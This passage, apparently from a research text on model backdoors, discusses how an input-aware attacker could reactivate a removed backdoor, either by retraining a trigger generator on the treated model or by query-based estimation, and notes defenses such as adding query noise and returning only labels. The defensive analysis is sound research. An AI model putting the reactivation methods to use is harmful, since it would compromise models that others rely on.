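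An input-aware attacker is well placed to try to reactivate the backdoor because they already have a trigger generator. If they obtained the treated model, they could train the generator further against it. If they could only query the model, they would have to estimate how each change to the trigger affects the output. *Breaking the False Sense of Security* reports that its attack works less well when the defender adds noise to every query. A defender who runs the model as an online service could also return only the predicted label, withholding the probabilities that guide the attacker's search.
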